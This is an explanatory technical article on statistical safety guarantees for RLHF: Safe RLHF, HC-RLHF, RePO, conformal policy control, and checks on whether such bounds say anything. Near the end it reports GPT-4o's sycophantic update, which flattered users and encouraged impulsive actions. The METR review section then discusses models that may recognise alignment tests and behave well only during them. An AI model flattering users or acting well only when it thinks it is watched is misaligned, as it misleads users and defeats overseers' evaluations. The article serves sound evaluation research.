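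### Safe RLHF and its cost model

To apply this scheme to a chat model, a developer needs a numerical measure of harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores, on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

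The labels set the zero point of such a score, because comparisons alone can't. The training loss treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is defined as 0, on the border between safe and unsafe. The cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero in the first of three rounds, and about 85% in the later rounds, which included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

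Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but they found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises when the average is over the limit and falls when it is under. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the policy's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Safe RLHF still gives no bound on the chance that a new training run will end with an average cost over the limit.

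### The high-confidence version

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF and called the result HC-RLHF. Here g is the policy's average cost minus a threshold τ. Training maximizes the reward, with a KL penalty, subject to

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ.

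The extra term is deliberately pessimistic because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same prompts, which makes the selected version look safer on those prompts than it is. With 128 responses in a batch and 4,000 test prompts, the formula gives a K of about 0.50, roughly 25 times the margin in the final test.

The final test samples responses to m held-out prompts. If their costs have an average of c and a standard deviation of s, the upper bound is

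U = c + t · s / √m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and large m. HC-RLHF returns the policy if U is at most τ. (The published listing compares U with 0, which is correct only when τ = 0.)

Under the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy whose average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. HC-RLHF can return such a policy only if the test's upper bound falls below the true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, and that rare harmful requests may become common.

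The HC-RLHF experiments involved training three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The learned cost model rated 97–99% of each policy's responses as safe. GPT-4o mini also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 unseen prompts.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
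| Qwen2.5 3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF has a clear lead in helpfulness, but its lead in harmlessness is borderline with only 100 prompts. This is odd because the method differs mainly in having a stricter safety constraint.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee only on the smallest model. They ran HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none had an average cost above zero on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, the probability that an unsafe model passes is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the promised 10%. But no candidate was unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test can reject one. It also relied on the learned cost model to classify policies as safe or unsafe, with no human check.

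In another experiment, they trained one Llama model with each method at each of five thresholds. Both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

### A threshold without a zero

HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels. Chittepu and colleagues say the label terms artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. They treat any response with a cost above 0 as harmful, but they describe no way to set the zero point without the labels.

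Any score fitted only to comparisons has an arbitrary zero. Adding 3 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged but turn a passing average of −2 into a failing average of 1. The theorem is still correct about the learned cost, but whether a policy passes could depend on incidental details such as the network's starting weights.

Restoring the labels would give the threshold a meaning, but Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can outweigh labels. Five responses to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, so a safe response that loses several comparisons may end up with a positive cost. This argument doesn't quite fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which counts a response's label once for every pair that contains it, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons.

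Pandit and colleagues' examples of the cost model's mistakes are better evidence. The model classified a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Pandit and colleagues replace it with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. The classifier's output lies between 0 and 1, so a threshold on it has a clearer meaning. The guarantee behind the word "certifiable" concerns optimization. For rewards between 0 and R, the exact optimum exceeds the cost limit by at most ε if the penalty's weight is at least R/ε. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method still limits only the average cost.

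### Passing with 1% severe harm

An average can hide rare harm even when the cost model is perfect. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 test responses, of which 990 are harmless, with a cost of −1, and 10 are severely harmful, with a cost of 49. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 5. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.65 · 5/√1,000, or 0.26, so the upper bound is about −0.24 and the policy passes. If the true rate of severe harm is also 1%, a million responses will include about 10,000 severely harmful ones. The theorem still holds, because the harmless responses bring the average below zero.

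The normal approximation also fails when harm is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a cost of 1,100 and the rest have a cost of −1. The true average is 0.1, so the policy is unsafe by the theorem's definition. But a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful response. Every sampled cost is then −1, so the standard deviation is zero and the upper bound is −1. The test therefore passes this unsafe policy 37% of the time, well above its stated limit of 5%.

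Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution but does require a known range for the costs. If costs run from −1 to 49, the margin for 1,000 responses is 1.9, so the policy with 1% severe harm fails. With about 15,000 responses and the same average cost, the margin would be narrow enough for the policy to pass.

### Limits on individual responses and on the tail

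Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a response with a cost of −10 offsets one with a cost of 5. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost made it no safer.

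RePO replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. In the example with 1% severe harm, this raises the average cost from −0.5 to 0.49. The table shows the share of safe responses after training Alpaca-7B.

| Method | Safe, by the learned cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

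RePO did better according to both judges. The gap between the columns is a reason to be cautious about relying on the learned cost, although Peng and colleagues used mostly different prompts for GPT-4, which may explain part of the gap. In their theory, a strong enough penalty enforces the limit on every response, but in practice they cap the penalty, and they give no confidence bound.

Other methods limit the most harmful responses. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes chance constraints, which limit the probability that harm exceeds a chosen level. In its measurements, safety training lowered the average harm score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.43 to 0.35 but raised the score at an upper quantile from 0.71 to 0.74, so limiting the average isn't enough.

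In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim for first-order stochastic dominance, meaning the new policy exceeds any given cost no more often than the reference policy does. Their method, RAD, sorts each policy's costs, compares the two lists position by position, and requires the total improvement to reach a chosen amount. They report less harm with RAD than with Safe RLHF, including on prompts from a separate benchmark.

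However, positions where the new policy is worse don't reduce RAD's total. Suppose the reference policy's costs are all 0, and the new policy's costs are −1 for 99% of responses and 49 for 1%. The total improvement is 0.99, which could satisfy the constraint even though the new policy is far worse in the highest-cost 1%. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their total doesn't certify dominance. They also allow weights on the positions, and putting all the weight on the highest-cost 1% would make the new policy fail.

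A simpler Seldonian test would count harmful responses. If people find 10 harmful responses among 1,000, an exact binomial bound puts the true rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. A developer who wants a limit of 1% would reject the policy. This test doesn't require a cost scale or a normal approximation, but it requires many labels when the limit is strict. Certifying a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 responses, none of them harmful, and certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million.

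### Conformal policy control

A Seldonian test accepts or rejects a finished policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead adjust the policy until its estimated risk is acceptable. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is already at most α, and an optimized policy π whose risk is unknown. For any β > 0, they define a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to

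min( π(y | x), β · π₀(y | x) ).

A very small β gives the safe policy π₀, and a very large β gives the optimized policy π. A developer can sample from the policies in between without retraining, by drawing a response from π₀ and accepting it with probability min(π/π₀, β) / β.

The method estimates the risk at each β by reweighting existing responses from the safe policy. Each response's weight is its density under the adjusted policy divided by its density under the safe one. The method then adds an imaginary response with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight to account for the next, unseen response.

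Suppose the safe policy gives brief answers 90% of the time and detailed ones 10% of the time, while the optimized policy gives detailed answers 60% of the time. False claims appear in 1% of brief answers and 10% of detailed ones, and the developer will accept a 5% risk. The table is calculated for 1,000 calibration responses with exactly these proportions.

| β | Detailed answers | Estimated risk | With the allowance |
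|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 43% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 60% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

The method tries values of β from the smallest upward and stops before the first one that exceeds the limit. Of these four values, it would choose 2.5.

This procedure extends conformal risk control, an older method that tunes a setting on calibration data. The older method requires the calibration and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one source. It also requires the loss to move in only one direction as the setting increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) notes that the older method can fail arbitrarily badly without this second condition. Responses from the old and new policies aren't exchangeable, but Prinster and colleagues can correct for the difference because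 they know the probability each policy assigns to a response. The prompts must still come from an unchanged source.

If losses lie between 0 and B, their theorem gives

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 0.05 and B = 1, the limit is 6% if ε is 0.01 and 14.5% if ε is 0.1. The theorem also requires exact weights, but computing them over many rounds is impractical. Prinster and colleagues approximate the earlier policies with a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

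The allowance for the next response keeps the policy close to the safe one. With 1,000 calibration responses and a limit of 5%, the allowance alone reaches the limit once any response becomes about 53 times as likely as under the safe policy, even if no calibration response was harmful. The adjusted policy can therefore be at most about 4 nats from the safe policy, much closer than the fully trained policies discussed earlier, so the method avoids a vacuous bound by giving up most of the optimization. Reaching 27 nats would take more than 10 trillion calibration responses.

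### Average risk or a probability of failure

The conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as prompts and responses. Suppose the procedure returns a harmless policy for 90% of calibration sets and a policy that causes harm half the time for the other 10%. The average risk is 5%, so the procedure meets a conformal limit of 5%. A Seldonian guarantee with the same limit and δ = 0.05 rules this procedure out, because 10% of calibration sets lead to a policy over the limit and only 5% may. But the Seldonian guarantee doesn't limit how harmful a failing policy can be, so up to 5% of calibration sets could lead to a policy that always causes harm. A developer who will release only one policy may care more about the Seldonian probability, while the conformal average suits someone who repeats the procedure many times.

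Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on three tasks. In medical question answering, they split GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers into claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, removing one true claim from a set of three true and one false raises it from 25% to 33%. Their extended version of conformal risk control kept the average false share at or below each target. It also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, one of which was more cautious because it gives a high-probability guarantee. This experiment filtered finished answers and didn't adjust a policy.

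The second task was choosing training examples for regression models on three datasets while avoiding forbidden examples. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at its 20% target, and prediction errors still fell.

The third task is the closest to preference tuning. Prinster and colleagues used several rounds of DPO to improve a 14-million-parameter language model that proposed sequences for an artificial problem modeled on protein design. Without control, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Control kept the violation rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because fewer proposals were wasted. A chat developer would need a far lower limit on harmful responses than any tested in the three tasks.

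## How to tell whether a guarantee is informative

The table lists five ways to check whether a guarantee is informative, roughly in order of effort. The easiest checks are often enough to decide.

| Check | What to measure | What counts against the guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the bound | Its value with a number for every constant | It is no better than what was known without it | An hour or so, no new data |
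| Estimate coverage | Density ratios of the tuned policy's responses | Ratios too large for the bound to be useful | One extra scoring pass per response |
| Test the ambiguity set | The distance between old and new data | It exceeds the radius | Unlabeled prompts, or new labels for preference shift |
| Grade the tuned policy | People's grades of its responses | Grades below the floor, or falling as proxy reward rises | About 1,000 grades per policy |
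| Plant a failure | The reported bound, with and without a known flaw | The bound stays the same while true reward falls | From one extra test to one training run per flaw |

### Put numbers in the bound

A guarantee is informative if its bound, with a number in place of every symbol, improves on the best figure available without the theorem. For a score between 0 and 1, that figure is at least 0, and usually it is the reference policy's score or a lower bound estimated from a held-out test set.

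If a paper leaves out a constant that has a known limit, readers can still check whether the bound is vacuous at the constant's most favorable value. The bound for Wasserstein DPO is vacuous even with its coverage constant at the maximum, so it is vacuous whatever the constant's actual value. Readers can't run this check if the missing constant has no known limit.

Solving for the break-even point also shows what to measure next. Suppose the average proxy reward is 0.85, the sampling term is 0.012, the reward model's error e is 0.05 and the reference policy scores 0.60. The floor stays above 0.60 only if the coverage constant C is below 4.8. Because C is at least exp(KL/2), the floor can't show an improvement over the reference for any policy more than about 3.1 nats from the reward model's training data.

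### Coverage from the tuned policy's own responses

Samples from the reference policy give poor estimates of coverage because they miss the responses that tuning has made much more common. In the earlier example, tuning raises one response's probability from 10⁻¹² to 1%, which makes C 10,000. A million samples from the reference policy have a one-in-a-million chance of including that response. Every other response has a density ratio of 0.99, so samples that miss this one give an estimate of 0.99 for C. Among 1,000 samples from the tuned policy, about 10 are this response, each with a density ratio of 10¹⁰.

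To run the check, the developer samples responses from the tuned policy and adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under each policy. The difference between the two sums is the log of the density ratio. The average of these logs estimates the KL divergence, and the average of the ratios estimates C². The developer should look at the largest ratios as well as the average log, which is only 0.22 in this example.

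Both sums have to use the sampling settings that produced the responses. Many developers cut off improbable tokens when they sample. If they did this when collecting the reward model's training data, those tokens had a probability of zero, and C is infinite if the tuned policy ever uses one. If another company's model wrote the training responses, the developer may be unable to compute their probabilities.

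This check can reveal poor coverage but can't confirm good coverage. If tuning raises the rare response to only one in 100,000, C is still about 10, but 1,000 samples from the tuned policy would miss it 99% of the time. There is a way to limit the damage from such responses. Choose a cutoff R and apply the coverage inequality only to responses with ratios up to R. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model can be wrong by at most 1 on the others, so

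gap between proxy and true reward ≤ C_R · e + (share of the policy's responses with ratios above R).

Here C_R² is the average density ratio over the policy's responses, counting any ratio above R as zero. A developer can estimate both terms from samples, because neither depends on how extreme the largest ratios are. In the 1% example with R = 2 and e = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.06, compared with 500 from the original inequality. Allowing for sampling error with 1,000 responses raises the limit to about 0.07. For a policy 27 nats from its reference, almost every response has an enormous ratio, so no cutoff makes both terms small.

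### Reusing old labels

A developer who already has graded responses from the reference policy can use them to estimate the tuned policy's quality. Importance sampling does this by weighting each grade by the response's density ratio w. The usual check on the result is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative. Suppose 90% of 1,000 graded responses are paragraphs and 10% are lists, while the tuned policy writes each half the time. The effective sample size is 360. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version that divides the number of samples by the exponential of the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights. It gives 600 here.

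Both formulas use only the responses in the sample, so they can be far too optimistic. If a million reference samples all miss the rare response, their weights are equal and both formulas return a million. The reweighted average of a score between 0 and 1 is still within about 0.01 of the truth, because the sample misses only 1% of the policy's output. But if that 1% is severely harmful, the estimated rate of severe harm is zero.

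Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(KL) samples are enough when the log density ratios of the tuned policy's responses cluster around their average. The PPO summarizer that Chang and colleagues trained is 16.3 nats from its reference, so it would need about 12 million graded responses. At 27.2 nats, the number exceeds 600 billion. For the probability of a rare event, the relevant KL divergence is between the reference policy and the tuned policy's responses within that event. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) starts from the same condition. If the rare response is the only harmful one, estimating its probability takes about 10¹² reference samples, even though the policy as a whole is only 0.22 nats from the reference.

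Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the sampled weights. Their proof suggests a simpler test, which is to average the density ratios in the sample. Their expected average under the reference policy is exactly 1, so an average well below 1 in a large sample means the sample has missed much of what the tuned policy does. With 10,000 reference samples and a tuned policy 27.2 nats from the reference, the average would almost certainly be close to zero.

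Many implementations rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this warning. The rescaled estimate can fail badly, as an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows. Suppose the developer uses the same 10,000 samples to estimate what share of the tuned policy's responses have a log density ratio below 18.2. There is at least a 99.98% chance that the estimate will be 100%, even though the true share could be close to zero.

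Another diagnostic measures how heavy the tail of the ratios is. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest ratios, the top 300 in a sample of 10,000. The distribution's shape parameter, k, is higher when the tail is heavier, and the variance is finite if k is below 0.5. They found that estimates remain usable up to a k of about 0.7 if values from the fitted curve replace the largest ratios, and they recommend warning the user above that. They also recommend repeating the fit with each ratio multiplied by the quantity of interest, here the grade or the harm score. A low k can mislead in the same way as a high effective sample size, since a sample that misses the rare response has no heavy tail to fit.

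### Whether the shift is inside the ambiguity set

A DRO guarantee covers only shifts within its radius, so the developer has to choose that radius before seeing the test data. Choosing it afterwards makes the claim circular. In the total-variation experiments of Mandal and colleagues, DPO did best with a different radius on each of its three tests. Picking the best radius after each test would give no prediction about a fourth.

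A developer can use past changes to fix the radius in advance. Suppose the developer has 20 months of prompts and measures the divergence from each month to the next. If the next change is like the previous 19, with no trend, it has only a 5% chance of being the largest so far, so the largest past change is a reasonable radius. A new product or a launch in another country would break that assumption. Wang and colleagues instead estimated a radius with a gold model, which a developer working from human comparisons doesn't have.

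After release, the developer can test whether the real shift is outside the set. For a KL set, the developer can sort the old and new prompts into topics and calculate the divergence between the topic shares. Grouping prompts cannot raise the KL divergence, so a value above the radius proves that the shift is outside the set. The test cannot prove that the shift is inside, because prompts may also have changed within a topic. With 1,000 new prompts and 50 topics, sampling noise alone produces a value of about 0.025, so using many more topics would require far more prompts.

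A classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones can give a lower bound on the total variation between them. If its accuracy is a when tested on equal numbers of each, the total variation is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 75% on 2,000 held-out prompts gives an estimated lower bound of 0.5, which puts the shift outside a set of radius 0.4 even after allowing for sampling error.

Wasserstein distances are much harder to estimate. The obvious method is to pair each old prompt with a new one so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. But even if both samples come from the same source, their prompts differ, so the estimate is above zero when the true distance is zero. In d dimensions, the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbor in a sample of n shrinks like n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as many prompts, which is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions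 and about 10¹²³³ in 4,096.

If embeddings of length 1 were spread evenly over all directions in 4,096 dimensions, almost any two would be about 1.4 apart. Two samples of 10,000 prompts from the same source would then appear to be about 1.4 apart, although the true distance is zero. Real embeddings vary in far fewer directions, so the problem is less severe. The developer should still check for it first by splitting the old prompts in half and measuring the distance between the halves. If this distance exceeds the radius, the matching method can't test the guarantee.

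Comparing average embeddings works better. The distance between the old and new averages is never more than the Wasserstein distance, and its sampling error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With 10,000 prompts in each sample, that error is at most about 0.014, so if the sample averages are 0.05 apart, the shift is outside any set with a radius of 0.03. Like the topic test, this comparison can show that a shift is outside the set, but not that it is inside.

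Measuring preference shift requires new labels, and one label per pair isn't enough to estimate how often people now choose each response. Labeling each of 500 pairs 20 times would take 10,000 labels, and noise would still add about 0.025 to the estimated KL divergence.

### Grades on the tuned policy's responses

Grading the policy the developer intends to release avoids the coverage problem. The developer samples prompts from current users, generates one response to each, and asks people to grade the responses from 0 to 1. With 1,000 grades, the true average is at least the sample average minus 0.039, with 95% confidence. This lower bound doesn't depend on C or e, so it is just as tight at 27 nats as at 3. It applies only to this policy and this source of prompts, and every retrained version needs new grades.

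Comparing the grades with the proxy reward also measures the error that C·e is supposed to limit. A developer who grades several checkpoints can see whether grades and proxy reward diverge during training. The coverage check helps the developer choose which responses to grade. If 1% of responses have extreme density ratios, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten of them, but a developer can easily generate 10,000 responses and separately grade the hundred or so with the highest ratios.

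A language model judge can do much of the grading if people check some of it. The estimate is the judge's average grade over a large sample plus the average of human grade minus judge grade on a smaller sample. If both kinds of grade have a standard deviation of 0.3 and their difference has one of 0.15, grading 10,000 responses with the judge and 500 others with both is about as precise as 1,700 human grades. The correction removes any bias the judge has relative to people, including bias it shares with the reward model. Without the human sample, the judge and the reward model could agree because both overrate lists.

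### Planted failures

The last check is an experiment in which the right answer is known. The developer introduces a flaw or a shift, runs the whole method, and looks at the resulting bound. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their labels and measured gold reward, which tests how well a method withstands noise. Testing a guarantee also requires recording whether the bound gets worse when the policy does.

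For a DRO method, the developer can test one shift inside the uncertainty set and one outside it. For example, a KL radius of 0.15 covers a shift in which a group grows from 5% to 20% of the data, but not one in which it grows to 50%. If the average loss on held-out data with a 20% share is clearly higher than the reported worst-case loss, the guarantee has failed on a shift it should cover. A high loss at 50% doesn't contradict the guarantee, because that shift is outside the set.

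To test a guarantee for a reward method, the developer can add 0.3 to the score of every list. If every member of an ensemble receives this bonus, the members will disagree no more than before, so a bound based on their disagreement won't change. An unchanged bound counts against the guarantee, even if the policy happens to perform well.

A safety test is easier to check because the check needs only one unsafe policy. Chittepu and colleagues ran their test 30 times, but no candidate was unsafe, so the runs couldn't show how often the test passes an unsafe policy. A developer could train a policy whose average cost is slightly above the limit and run the final test on 300 fresh sets of prompts. If δ is 0.05, the policy should pass about 15 times or fewer.

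Someone outside the team should choose which flaws to plant. They should also include clean runs, because a method that always raises an alarm would detect every flaw. If the method detects 20 out of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate for flaws of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. This result doesn't extend to kinds of flaw that nobody planted.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 involved no formal theorem, but it shows how several favorable tests can miss the same problem. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

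According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations of a model update generally looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, and the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within two days of completing the rollout, the company could see that something was wrong, and it began to restore the earlier version.

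The A/B test failed because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating that the model was trained on. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and both the reward and the test favored agreeable answers. Testing more users would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. Neither coverage nor prompt shift explains the failure, because the test examined the new model's own responses with real users.

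OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately couldn't rule out this combined effect. It might have helped to run a deliberately sycophantic model through the same evaluations. If that model had also scored well, the good results for the real update would have been weak evidence against sycophancy.

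Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behavior problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users willing to give feedback.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A conclusion can be right even if the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. The argument rests on judgments rather than a theorem, and it rates claims in terms such as "somewhat unlikely". For example, it rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment as very unlikely and supports this with four weaker claims, based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process and alignment tests.

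Four such claims together provide less evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. If four independent tests would each miss a misaligned model half the time, the chance that all four miss it is about 6%. But if they all miss it in the same cases, because the model recognizes the tests and behaves well in them, the chance stays at 50%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes.

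*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

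A planted failure addresses that last doubt by testing whether a report would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model. If it would have, the conclusion adds little to what readers already believed. The reason for accepting the conclusion also matters. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for each more capable model, even if it held well for the last one.

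Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

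In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a broader obstacle: AI companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that others can cleanly verify or refute. A theorem has this form because it states its assumptions and a conclusion, but readers can check it only if the developer also publishes the measurements.

### What a paper or developer should report

To let readers rely on a guarantee, a paper or developer would have to report:

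- the value of the bound with every constant filled in, beside the trivial limit, the reference policy's score and an ordinary test-set bound
- the source of the reward model's training responses, and the distribution of density ratios over the tuned policy's responses, including the largest
- the radius, when and how the developer chose it, how many others they tried, and the measured size of the shift it is meant to cover
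- people's grades of the final policy's responses, the question the graders answered, and whether training used the same kind of rating
- every planted failure, including those the method missed, and the number of false alarms on clean runs
- the exact policy, sampling settings and prompt source that the guarantee covers, and which changes would require new tests

The first two items need no human labels, so even a small research group could include them. When developers are unwilling to publish prompts or model probabilities, an outside reviewer can run the checks privately, but readers need to know what the reviewer had to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.
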